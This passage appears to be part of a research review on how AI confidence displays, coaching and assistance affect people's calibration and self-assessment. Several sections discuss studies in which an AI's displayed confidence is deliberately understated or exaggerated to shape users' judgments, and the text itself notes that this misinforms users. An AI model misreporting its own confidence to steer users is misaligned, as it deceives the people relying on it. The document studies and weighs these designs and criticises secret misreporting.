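Someone who says they are 95% sure a cell is a blast is giving odds of 19 to 1. With a slope of 0.29, the actual odds are 19^0.29, or about 2.4 to 1, so only 70% of those cells are blasts. With a slope of 0.55, the actual odds are about 5 to 1, so 83% of them are blasts. People who had seen the cautious display were still too extreme, but their 95% was much closer to the truth.

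The improvement was large enough to make their probabilities useful. Adding up the parts of the Brier score gives this group roughly 0.255 before they saw the AI, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time, and about 0.223 afterwards. The other two groups remained above 0.25.

By the end, the novices' calibration error (0.041) was close to the cautious model's (0.036), but they erred in opposite directions. The model was underconfident, giving probabilities too close to 50% for its accuracy, while the novices were still overconfident. A given probability can be a better fit for a person who is right 74% of the time than for a model that is right 94% of the time.

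### A level of caution

The novices could have improved by becoming more cautious in all their judgments or by learning which cells were hard. Their discrimination rose by 0.010, which was not clearly more than in the other groups. It rose by 0.006 more than in the group that saw labels, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.014. The number of right answers increased by a similar amount in all three groups.

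However, a discrimination score can miss important differences. The researchers illustrate this with two perfectly calibrated ways of judging cells that both have a discrimination score of 0.083. One gives 0% to a sixth of the cells, 100% to another sixth and 50% to the rest. The other gives 21% to half the cells and 79% to the other half.

Suppose a doctor treats a patient whenever the probability of disease is above a threshold t. Treating a sick patient gains 1 − t, and treating a healthy one loses t. At a threshold of 25%, the doctor gains an average of 0.292 per patient from the first set of judgments and 0.269 from the second. At 50%, the doctor gains 0.083 from the first set and 0.144 from the second. So a learner's judgments could become more useful for some decisions without changing the discrimination score.

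The researchers therefore undid any general rescaling, then compared the full range of judgments before and after the AI's input. If the later judgments were more spread out, they would be more useful at any threshold a doctor chose.

The novices' predictions were only slightly more spread out. The increase looked about the same in the group that saw only labels, which gave no information about how hard a cell was, so it probably reflects the small improvement in accuracy that all the groups shared. The AI's converted predictions were far more spread out than the novices', so the novices still had plenty to learn.

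The novices who saw the cautious display therefore seem to have learned how cautious to be overall, but little or nothing about which cells called for caution. The researchers added this analysis after planning the study and compared the distributions only by eye, but the result agrees with the discrimination scores. The analysis does not rule out a small gain in discrimination. The participants also saw only 100 predictions, with no explanations, so teaching that responds to a learner's mistakes might do better.

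### When a truthful AI is a poor example

An accurate AI that reports its confidence truthfully will usually report high confidence, and less accurate users who copy that confidence can become overconfident in their own answers. For example, a well-calibrated model that is right 94% of the time is about 94% confident on average. A novice who is right 70% of the time should be about 70% confident, so adopting the model's level would make them overconfident by 24 points.

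The problem grows as the AI improves. A perfectly accurate, well-calibrated AI would give every cell either 0% or 100%, which is the same as telling the user the right answer. Its confidence would then be only outcome feedback, which the novices in all three groups had already received for 100 rounds.

The experiment supports only part of this argument. Confidence alignment suggests that people who saw the well-calibrated display should have given more extreme answers, but their slope did not change. Perhaps there was little room for this, since almost half of the novices' answers were already at most 10% or at least 90%. The bonus may also have discouraged extreme answers, because a confident mistake greatly reduced the chance of winning it. The truthful display did not help here, but it did no clear harm. Li and colleagues provide the evidence that an accurate, confident AI can make people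 worse calibrated.

One response is to adjust the AI's displayed confidence to suit the user. Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident people a less confident AI, and NUS Computing describes a hypothetical system that would encourage underconfident users and restrain overconfident ones in this way. But a system that shows 70% when the true figure is 97% misinforms the user about the AI, and a doctor who believed the lower number might reject a correct diagnosis.

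*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* anticipates this objection and rejects secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. It proposes separating the AI's calibrated probability, which users should always be able to see, from the number used for teaching, which designers should openly label and explain. For example, a training program could display the AI's confidence as 97% and add that a beginner should be about 70% sure of a similar cell. Nobody has shown that this would work as well as the cautious display did. People who saw both numbers might let the higher one raise their confidence, or ignore the lower one because they knew it wasn't the AI's own confidence.

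It is also unclear how far the original result extends. The experiment used one task, one model and untrained participants, most of whom finished within an hour. It did not test whether participants were still more cautious a day later or on a different task.

### Exaggerating to improve decisions

Designers also have a reason to make an AI overstate its confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people made better final decisions when they saw exaggerated confidence.

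Participants answered two-option questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments or people's incomes. They marked their answer and confidence on a scale, saw advice on the same scale and could then change their response. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, not the output of a real AI. These averages were roughly calibrated and more accurate than most individuals, but people changed their responses only about half the time.

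From the responses of 246 people, Vodrahalli and colleagues built a model of how users react to advice. It predicts whether a person will change a response at all and, if so, by how much. They then used it to search for the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. Their formula can be written in terms of odds:

displayed odds = e^β × (original odds) ^ α

The original odds are those in favor of the answer the AI recommends, so the formula changes the AI's stated confidence but never its recommendation. If α and β are both 1, for instance, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 80% becomes 92%. The search produced a large β, which raises the confidence of even the weakest advice well above 50%. Vodrahalli and colleagues think β came out large because people take little notice of advice below a certain level of confidence.

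The researchers tested the formula on 50 new people in the United States for each of the four tasks. Some saw the original confidence and others saw an exaggerated one. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. It helped most with paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time. In a further test in Britain, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

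Exaggerating the AI's confidence worked because people had been giving too little weight to advice that was better than their own judgment. They were right 64% to 73% of the time alone, while the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time. When the user knows more than the AI, the same exaggeration could make decisions worse. Vodrahalli and colleagues' analysis shows that the best confidence level to display may be too high or too low, depending on how the user misjudges the advice.

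People also became more confident in the right answers, but this doesn't mean they were better calibrated. The researchers scored people by adding their confidence when an answer was right and subtracting it when the answer was wrong, so people could raise their scores just by becoming more certain of answers that were mostly right. The researchers did not test anyone's unaided judgment afterwards.

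A designer may therefore have to choose between helping users now and teaching them for later. Exaggerated confidence led people to use good advice, while understated confidence improved how well novices performed alone. No experiment has compared the two effects in the same people, and the two goals may not always conflict. A more confident AI might, for instance, help an underconfident user both now and later.

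It may also be possible to improve decisions without exaggerating the AI's confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested 703 people on a card game, varying how closely the AI's confidence aligned with their own. People made better decisions when the alignment was closer. Adjusting the AI's confidence so that it was well calibrated at each level of the players' own confidence also helped. This adjustment makes the AI's stated confidence more informative for the user while keeping it truthful.

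Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and do not propose it for practical use. It may also persuade people only up to a point. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, found that a moderately confident tone moved users towards the AI's position, but that overly confident language could make them less willing to change their minds.

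Repeated use could weaken the effect further. The participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study never learned which answers were right, so they had no way to notice that the AI's stated confidence was exaggerated. With feedback, they might have learned to discount it, as people did with an overconfident AI in *Learning to Trust*.

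## AI as a coach for self-assessment

When an AI displays its own confidence, any improvement in the user's calibration is a side effect. An assistant could also train users directly, by collecting their answers and probabilities and showing them how closely those probabilities match how often they are right, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainer did. Software could do this at little expense during ordinary work, using questions from people's own jobs, so the training would not have to carry over from trivia to their work.

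### How a coach would work

The coach asks the user for an answer and the probability that it is correct, and then shows its own answer. The order matters because a user who has already seen the AI's answer can't report how sure she would have been without it. Answering first takes extra time, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit work where efficiency is the priority.

The coach then stores the answer, the probability and the subject, and finds out whether the answer was right. It might check an answer key, run code or wait to see whether a predicted event happens. After enough answers, it shows the user how often she was right at each level of confidence and gives her more practice in the subjects where her confidence was furthest from her accuracy.

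Separate records for each subject could improve discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose a lawyer says she is 80% sure of each of 200 answers, half about contracts and half about tax. She gets 95% of the contract questions right and 65% of the tax questions. Her overall hit rate is 80%, so she would appear perfectly calibrated in an overall report. If she used a report by subject to change her confidence to 95% for contracts and 65% for tax, her discrimination score would rise from 0 to 0.0225 (0.15²), and her Brier score would fall from 0.16 to 0.1375.

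Users may already know which subjects they are good at. Glenberg and Epstein's music and physics students could tell which subject they would do better in, but not which texts within a subject they would do better on. To teach such people anything new, an AI coach would need to use narrower categories, such as particular kinds of tax question.

Extra practice in weak areas also makes progress harder to measure. The practice questions are harder for the user than her usual ones, so the hard-easy effect will make her look more overconfident even if her self-knowledge hasn't changed. To see whether she is improving, the coach should test her on a separate, random sample of her usual questions.

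### How many answers a coach needs

A coach can easily mistake bad luck for overconfidence. If a user has a probability p of being right on each of n unrelated questions, luck typically moves her hit rate by the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For answers given at 90%, this is about 7 percentage points with 20 answers and 3 points with 100.

A perfectly calibrated user who gives 20 answers with 90% confidence gets 18 right on average, but about one time in eight she gets 16 or fewer. A coach that relied on this result alone would tell her to say 80% or less. It could also miss real overconfidence, because a user whose 90% answers are right only 80% of the time still gets at least 18 out of 20 about one time in five. With 100 answers at 90% confidence, such mistakes become rare. A perfectly calibrated user would get 80 or fewer right only about one time in 500.

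Luck also distorts summary scores. A perfectly calibrated user who gives 20 answers, four each at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence, would have an expected calibration error of about 0.16 on average from luck alone. With 100 answers, it would still be about 0.07. Researchers can still compare groups in an experiment because luck inflates everyone's score, but an individual user might take a score of 0.16 as evidence of a fault she needs to correct.

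Keeping a separate record for each subject requires far more answers. With ten subjects, five confidence levels and 100 answers per level, the coach would need 5,000 in total. At 20 a day, collecting them would take 250 working days, or about a year, and the user's knowledge might change in that time.

A coach could reduce the problem by starting from what is typical of other people. When untrained people say they are 90% sure, they are right only about 75% of the time, so the coach might begin as if a new user had already given 20 such answers and got 15 right. If she then got 18 of her first 20 real answers right, the coach would estimate her true hit rate at (15 + 18)/40, or 82.5%. This would stop her from overreacting to luck, but much of her early advice would be the same correction everyone else gets.

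### When the AI marks the answers

Often there is no answer key, and the simplest solution is to let the AI decide whether the user was right. Its own mistakes then distort the record. On a two-option question, an AI that has the wrong answer will mark a right answer wrong and a wrong answer right. If the user is right a share a of the time, and the AI makes mistakes at a rate e that have nothing to do with hers, then:

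share marked right = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With an error rate of 10%, a user who is right 70% of the time appears to be right 66% of the time (0.63 + 0.03). A user who is well calibrated at 70% would therefore look slightly overconfident.

The AI may also share the user's mistakes. Suppose it still gets 10% of the questions wrong, but the user gives the same wrong answers. The AI marks these answers correct, so a user who is right 70% of the time appears to be right 80%.

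| User's actual hit rate | Apparent hit rate if the AI's mistakes are independent | Apparent hit rate if the user shares all the AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 70% |
| 70% | 66% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 100% |

Independent mistakes do the most harm to the records of people who are usually right. They also hide differences between subjects, because a 30-point gap between contracts and tax would shrink to 24 points. But a coach that knows its error rate can undo the distortion:

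actual hit rate = (share marked right − e)/(1 − 2e)

For the user in the second row, this gives (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80, or 70%.

The coach can't correct for shared mistakes in this way, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake as the user. Someone who learned a subject from the same AI may well share many of its mistakes. Her record would then measure how well her confidence predicts agreement with the AI. If she gave answers with 80% confidence and the AI marked 80% of them correct, she would look perfectly calibrated, even if only 70% were right.

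The coach therefore needs to check at least a random sample of answers against an independent source. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025) studied a practice-exam tool whose AI adapts its feedback to students' explanations and stated confidence. Some students reported checking this feedback themselves against material written by people.

### Three ways to train confidence

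Ma and colleagues tested several parts of this procedure in three experiments. All of them used the same income-prediction task as Li and colleagues.

The first experiment tested whether poor calibration is linked to poor use of an AI. Ninety-four people each made 20 predictions, stated their confidence, saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right on 15 of the 20. People with a larger calibration error were wrong more often, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34).

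Ma and colleagues call these errors under-reliance and over-reliance, but their measures count every wrong final answer. Someone who starts with a wrong answer and keeps it when the AI agrees counts as over-reliant, although the AI didn't mislead her. People who are bad at the task will therefore tend to score badly on both measures, as well as on calibration. This may be why Li and colleagues, who counted over-reliance only when people gave up a right answer, found less of it among people with larger calibration errors.

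People also made more final errors on questions where their confidence was mismatched, that is, where they were confident but wrong or unconfident but right. The analysis covered only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed and exactly one of them was right. On these questions, people who keep their answer when they are confident and switch to the AI's when they aren't will get every matched question right and every mismatched question wrong. The result shows that people act on their confidence, so it is important that their confidence be accurate.

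In the second experiment, 241 people made predictions without any AI. After 10 practice questions, everyone answered 20 more, and three of the four groups used a method meant to improve their calibration. The table compares these groups with the fourth, which used none.

| Method | What people did | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Before stating their confidence, they named facts that favored the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Lower | Higher |
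| Betting | Before stating their confidence, they bet up to ten coins on their answer, with 200 coins worth $1 | No significant difference | Higher |
| Calibration feedback | Before the 20 questions, they answered 20 others, learned the right answers and saw their hit rate at each confidence level | Lower | Higher |

Asking people to consider the opposite lowered their calibration error, but they found it more mentally demanding than the other methods. Betting had little effect on calibration, perhaps because the stakes were small. Calibration feedback worked without making the task less pleasant, though it took extra time and required questions with known answers.

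Accuracy rose in all three groups, which makes the improvement in calibration harder to interpret. If a person is 75% confident and right 65% of the time, her overconfidence halves when her accuracy rises to 70%, even if her confidence stays the same. The feedback group had also seen the right answers to 20 extra questions, so they may simply have learned more about who earns what. No method significantly changed the share of confident wrong answers or the share of unconfident right answers.

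People who had used no method had the worst calibration of the four groups, but they were more likely to think their confidence was appropriate than people who had considered the opposite or received feedback. So a coach should not judge its success by asking users whether they feel well calibrated.

### What happened when people had an AI

The third experiment tested whether calibration feedback also improves decisions made with an AI. Of 117 people, 57 had the feedback session first and 60 did not. Everyone then made 20 predictions, this time seeing the AI's suggestion and confidence after giving their own.

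The trained group's first answers had a lower calibration error than the untrained group's. When trained participants disagreed with the AI, they more often went with the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. They less often ended up wrong when the AI was right, and their final answers were more accurate. Unlike the untrained group, they also did better than the AI alone.

The trained group had much of this advantage before the AI gave any advice. They got 78% of their first answers right, compared with the AI's 75%, and seeing its suggestions did not significantly raise their accuracy. The most direct test of whether they had learned when to trust themselves is how often their final answer was right when their first answer differed from the AI's. They did not do significantly better on this than the untrained group. They were also no better at resisting the AI's mistakes.

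Following the more confident party can also cause errors. The trained group made fewer errors when the AI was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, but more when it was confident and wrong or unconfident and right. These mismatches between confidence and correctness are common even with a well-calibrated AI. In the first experiment, which chose its questions in the same way, the AI was wrong on one of the ten questions where its confidence was high and right on six of the ten where it was low, a total of seven mismatches in 20 questions.

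### A second test of the same feedback

*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used the same task and similar feedback, but found no improvement when people worked alone. In the main experiment, 159 participants each made 20 predictions, learning after each one whether they were right and whether their confidence had matched the result. They then saw a chart of their hit rate at each confidence level and a label of overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. For the next 20 predictions, one third worked alone and the rest had help from an AI.

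Among the 53 people who worked alone, accuracy went from 62% in the first stage to 60% in the second. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for their calibration error, but neither suggests a clear improvement. One set puts the error at 0.19 in both stages. The other puts it at 0.23 in the second stage, compared with an average of 0.24 across all participants in the first. Using a tolerance of five points, Cau and Spano classified 42 of the 53 as overconfident in the first stage and 44 in the second.

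The AI was right on 15 of the 20 questions in each stage, and its confidence was well calibrated. One group gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70%, and their calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.09. But the 0.09 is for their final answers, and their calibration error in the second stage was 0.16 before they saw the AI's advice on each question.

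People could get these results by copying the AI. Someone who always adopted its answer and confidence would be right 75% of the time and have a calibration error close to zero, without learning anything about herself. The overconfident people in this group gave the same final answer as the AI on 88% of questions, and they were also wrong on 86% of the questions it got wrong. Those who agreed with it more had a lower calibration error (a correlation of −0.54).

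Cau and Spano also tried an AI that adapted to each person's results in the first stage. It could show its answer at once, wait for the person's own answer, or offer no help. But 46 of the 53 people in this group were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so they all received the same kind of help. The group as a whole did not do significantly better than people with the ordinary AI.

Differences in design may explain why Ma and colleagues found an improvement without AI and Cau and Spano did not. Ma and colleagues compared people who had received feedback with people who hadn't. Everyone in Cau and Spano's experiment received feedback, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. Cau and Spano also took their starting score from the stage in which participants received feedback after every question. Nearly all of the improvement in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's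 trainees came after their first round of feedback. If Cau and Spano's participants improved as quickly, the starting score would already include that improvement.

The two studies may also have used different mixes of questions. Cau and Spano used equal numbers of people earning above and below $50,000. Ma and colleagues tried to keep their questions representative of the data, in which most people earn less than that. If they succeeded, participants who saw 20 right answers could have learned to say "below $50,000" more often, which would have raised their accuracy and reduced their overconfidence. A fairer test would give both groups the same practice questions and right answers, but show only one group how its confidence compared with its accuracy.

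### Feedback on how people use an assistant

A coach can also comment on how people work instead of on their confidence. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested this in August 2026 with 704 people in the UK. They practiced ten fraction arithmetic problems, seeing the correct solution after each. They then took a six-question test without AI and rated their confidence after each answer.

Most participants could use an AI assistant during practice. The assistant gave hints by default and a full answer only on request. After each problem, some of these participants received a short message, written by a language model, about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding next time. For example, if the assistant had done all the working, the message might point out that the user had practiced reading a solution instead of finding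 one.

Other participants got fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. Another group got both the messages and this points system, and a control group practiced without AI.

| | No AI | AI only | AI and messages | AI and points | AI and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | – | 18% | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| Right answers on the unaided test | 65% | 62% | 67% | 58% | 64% |
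| Average underestimate of test score (out of 6) | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The messages roughly halved the odds that a given person would ask for the full answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). They also raised the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test (odds ratio 1.51, 95% interval 0.98 to 2.33). People who received the messages asked for the full answer on about 12% of problems, compared with 17% for people who did not, and scored about five percentage points higher on the test. The points system did not clearly improve either result.

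Both intervals are wide and reach the value for no effect. The researchers had predicted the direction of each effect and used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. Two-sided tests would double these to about 0.05 and 0.06. The evidence that the messages helped is encouraging, but the effect could easily be much smaller in a repeat of the experiment.

People who practiced with the AI alone did slightly worse on the test than people who practiced without AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, range 0.42 to 1.51). Other experiments have found clearer harm. The researchers suggest that this assistant did less damage because people had to ask for full answers, and fewer than 40% of those with the AI alone ever did. People who also received the messages did about as well as those who practiced without AI, so the messages may have prevented harm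 more than they improved skill.

Self-assessment didn't improve. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they predicted their test scores or in their discrimination. Among people who had the AI, discrimination averaged about 0.73 or 0.74 with or without the messages.

This is less surprising because the researchers had instructed the language model never to comment on whether an answer was right or to predict how a person would do on a later test. The messages could include a remark that people had let the assistant do the work, but no information about how often their confidence was justified. People had to work that out from the correct solutions, which everyone saw. People in every group also underestimated their scores on average, so the usual warning about overconfidence would have been bad advice.

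The test was too short to measure each person's discrimination well. With six questions, each AUC is computed from at most nine comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one, and 303 of the 704 people had no AUC because their answers were all right or all wrong. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest improvement, although the averages show no sign of one.

### Why a planning tutor had an easier job

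Feedback on how people think can have effects that carry over to a new task and last at least a day. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* reports such effects for an AI tutor that taught people to plan ahead. In the main task, people moved a spider through a web in three steps, collecting a hidden reward or penalty at each. Before moving, they could pay $1 per location to see what it held. The largest rewards and penalties were at the final locations, so the best strategy was to inspect those first.

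Each click showed the tutor one step of a person's planning. The software had already calculated the value of every possible click, so it could work out how much worse a person's choice was than the best one:

loss = value of the best available click − value of the click the person made

After a poor click, the tutor made the person wait and highlighted the clicks that would have been better. A second group was told whether they had moved the spider in the right direction, and a third practiced without feedback. On a later test without feedback, where 0 meant chance and 100 meant perfect play, the tutored group averaged 94 points, the second group 74 and the third 77. People taught by the tutor began with a final location on 98% of the test problems, compared with about 65% in the other two groups.

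The advantage carried over to a five-step flight-planning task, where the tutor's group scored 75 points and the others about 57. In a separate experiment, people did the task 24 hours after the training, and the tutor's group scored 81, again higher than those who had practiced in other ways.

As with calibration, telling people whether a choice was right taught them little. But the tutor could identify the best click at every moment, whereas a calibration coach can't tell from a single answer what a person's confidence should have been. If the coach penalized someone for one wrong answer, it might only be punishing bad luck.

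The tutor also taught a simple rule, to look at the end first, and the researchers chose a new task in which that rule worked. The rule applies wherever the largest rewards come last, whereas a correction to a person's confidence may not suit a new subject. Planning well also doesn't depend on accurate self-assessment, since a person could plan almost perfectly and have no idea how well she had done.

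The closest equivalent in calibration training is teaching a habit of thought, such as looking for reasons why an answer might be wrong. Software could check each time whether the user had done this, even without access to the right answer. Ma and colleagues' second experiment suggests that the habit can improve calibration when the questions prompt people to use it, but they did not test whether people kept it up without the prompts.

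### Prompts that make users reflect

An AI's prompts can have effects that last after the prompts stop. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 knowledge workers write two professional briefs with an AI. For the first brief, some of them had to answer prompts to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. The AI tailored these prompts to each request.

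People who received the prompts wrote better briefs. Their second briefs, written without the prompts, were also better, and they gave the AI clearer goals and a clearer structure for the task. There was some evidence that they also remembered more about their topics three days later. However, participants wrote both briefs with AI help in a single session, so the study doesn't show that people had become better at working alone.

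The prompts also made people rate the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding. Asking people to consider the opposite had a similar drawback in Ma and colleagues' experiment. If users can turn such prompts off, many may do so even when the prompts help. Kewenig and colleagues studied how the prompts affected writing, prompting, memory and people's experience of the work, so it's unclear from their results whether planning a task more carefully also makes people better at judging the result.

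Evidence from courses addresses this question more directly but is weaker. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared undergraduate statistics students who used a language model with guidance, used one without restrictions, or did not use one. The guided group had the largest share of well-calibrated students and the strongest correlation between self-assessment and performance. Students with unrestricted use tended to be underconfident, while those without the model tended to be overconfident. These were exploratory results from one small course, and the paper does not treat them as proof that guidance improved self-monitoring. But they suggest that a coach should measure which way each student errs before correcting them.

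Students who used the practice-exam tool said they also used its reasoning and pacing strategies on their midterm. This is an encouraging sign of transfer, but self-reports can't show whether the students' confidence became more accurate.

Researchers have also built AI tools to support calibration. *An Integrated Machine Learning and Hierarchical Variance Decomposition Pipeline* (2026) describes work in which such support was linked to how much students learned, through its effect on how they studied. It also notes that classroom training in self-monitoring doesn't always improve calibration significantly. Students can learn more without becoming better judges of what they know, as Stone and Opel found with an art lecture. A convincing trial of an AI coach would therefore test students some weeks later, without the AI, and report their calibration and discrimination separately from their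 marks.

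## Why people misjudge themselves when an AI helps

Most people never see a record of how often they are right, so they judge how well they are doing from other signs, such as how easily the work went and how good the result looks. These signs are useful evidence of a lawyer's skill when she works alone, because if she writes a clear contract in an hour, she probably understands contracts. If an AI writes the draft, the work goes easily and the contract looks good whether or not she understands it.

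In Moore and Healy's model, a person estimates her score by combining what she expected with how the work felt. Suppose a student would get 12 out of 20 alone and 16 with an AI. She expected 12, but practicing with the AI felt like 16. If she weighs the two equally and doesn't account for the AI's help, she will predict 14 on a test without it, which is two points too high.

People made this kind of mistake before chatbots existed. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* describes research in which searching the internet made people more confident in their own knowledge. Hints can have the same effect. Ballotti (2026), in *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, cites work by Fisher and Oppenheimer on how people credit themselves with successes they owe to outside help.

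Someone who mistakes an AI's knowledge for her own will overestimate how well she would do alone. But in most experiments, people judge how well they did with the AI, and they can get that wrong simply because they think the AI is better than it is.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments for *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. In the first, 246 people solved 20 law-school logic problems with an AI. Participants used ChatGPT in a window beside the problems and had to consult it at least once on each. They rated their confidence after every answer and guessed their total score at the end.

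| | First experiment: AI | Second experiment: AI | Second experiment: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score (out of 20) | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average guess | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 77 | 83 | 73 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

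The first experiment had no comparison group of its own, so Fernandes and colleagues used results from 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI for an earlier study and scored 9.5 on average. The AI users scored about 3.5 points higher and overestimated their scores by about 3.5 points (the paper's summary gives these figures as three and four). In a statistical model, their bias towards overestimation was twice that of the earlier sample.

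The difference in scores is large enough that a comparison with an outside sample can show that ChatGPT helped. The comparison is much weaker evidence about self-assessment, because the two groups may already have differed in how highly they rated themselves.

The second experiment fixed this by including a group without AI, and the difference in bias disappeared. People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, and people without it by 3.9. The AI raised scores by 3.6 points and people's estimates of their scores by 3.5, so on average people accounted for almost all of its help. The two groups were also about equally able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

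Uneven exclusions also weaken this comparison. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. And because ChatGPT made the test easier, the hard-easy effect should have shrunk the overestimate, so an equal overestimate could hide some harm. There is no sign of this in the confidence ratings, though. If we read them as percentages, people without AI were about 75% confident and 49% right, while people with it were about 85% confident and 67% right. Overconfidence was therefore roughly 27 points without AI and 18 with it.

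### Did they misjudge themselves or the AI?

In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants to predict their scores before they started. Participants expected to get 16.0 of the 20 problems right with the AI, and after finishing they estimated that they had got 16.5 right. Most of the overestimate was therefore there before the work could feel easy or the answers could look good.

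Participants also thought ChatGPT would have got nearly 18 out of 20 right on its own, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. About 59% of them described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who copies an AI's answers and thinks the AI gets 18 right will naturally think she got about 18 too.

Both before and after the task, participants thought they would have got 11.6 questions right without AI. If they had been taking credit for ChatGPT's reasoning, this estimate should have risen. The researchers never tested them without AI, so we can't tell how accurate the estimate was, but using ChatGPT for an hour or less doesn't seem to have inflated it.

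Offering people money for accurate estimates made no visible difference. Participants in the second experiment could earn an extra 50 pence, and they overestimated by slightly more than people in the first. The sum was small, and because both groups in the second experiment had the offer, its effect can only be judged by comparing the two experiments. Still, the result makes lack of effort a less likely explanation for the overestimates.

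### Low scorers and AI experts

People with low scores usually overestimate themselves most, while people with high scores often underestimate themselves. Psychologists call this the Dunning-Kruger effect, and Fernandes and colleagues report that it disappeared when people used AI.

The raw scores don't show it disappearing. In the first experiment, the 110 people in the lowest group scored 10.8 on average and guessed 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5 points. The 22 people in the highest group all scored 16 and guessed 17.7 on average, an overestimate of only 1.7. The claim depends on the statistical model, which relates a person's guess to their skill:

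expected guess (as a share of the test) = Φ((θ + b)/σ)

Here θ is skill, b is the bias towards overestimation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts values on the skill scale into shares between 0 and 1. A person with skill θ gets a share Φ(θ) of the problems right. If σ is above 1, guesses vary less than skill, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones too low. The researchers estimated σ at 1.78 for the earlier sample and 1.53 for the second experiment's group without AI. For the two groups with AI, the estimates were 1.01 and 1.13, neither clearly different from 1.

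The table shows what the estimates from the first experiment imply for people at three levels of skill.

| Expected score (out of 20) | Expected guess without AI | Expected guess with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

The strongest of the three underestimates herself without AI, but with AI all three guess too high. The strongest does so by less, partly because she can't guess more than 20. So the effect vanished in the sense that strong performers joined weak ones in overestimating themselves, which isn't much of an improvement. There was also less difference in skill to perceive, because the top three of the four groups scored 14, 15 and 16, only one problem apart.

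People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments). Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems. But the correlations account for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants also rated their own AI literacy, and someone who overrates her test score may overrate her knowledge of AI for the same reason.

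### Asking for advice and being given it

In everyday use, people decide when to consult an AI, and those who do may already differ in confidence from those who don't. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* compared advice that people requested with advice they received at random.

Participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each. The AI's advice was a plan that ChatGPT had written beforehand. The researchers had secretly deleted one important step from it, or three in the later experiment.

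In the first experiment, 200 people could ask for the advice, and did so for 81% of the events. People asked more often when they had less confidence in themselves or more in the AI. Many then copied the advice, and 53% of the plans made with it scored above 80% for similarity to it. Plans made with the advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans by people who declined it. But only 15% of the plans made with the advice included the deleted step, compared with 30% of the other plans.

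Among people who asked for advice, those who were more self-confident wrote less complete plans. The paper suggests that the advice disrupted their calibration, meaning the correlation between self-confidence and completeness. That correlation is closer to a measure of discrimination, and it mostly compares different people. A simpler explanation is that self-confident people copied less, and copying was the easiest way to produce a complete plan. This could have happened even if they judged their own planning ability accurately.

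In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 146 people to receive advice on the second and third events and 154 to receive none, instead of letting them choose. This time, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and advice did not detectably change this relationship. The apparent damage in the first experiment may therefore have come from who asked for advice and how they used it, rather than from the advice itself.

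Advice clearly made people more confident in the AI. The paper says it also made them more confident in themselves, but average self-confidence after the task was the same with advice as without it. Advice did make self-confidence afterwards depend slightly less on self-confidence beforehand. People who started out unsure ended up a little surer than similar people without advice, and people who started out sure ended up a little less sure. The statistical evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.042).

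On the last event, which everyone planned alone, people who had received advice were no more confident in themselves than people who hadn't. This agrees with the unchanged 11.6 in the logic experiment, although two rounds of advice on unrelated events are a weak test of whether added confidence carries over.

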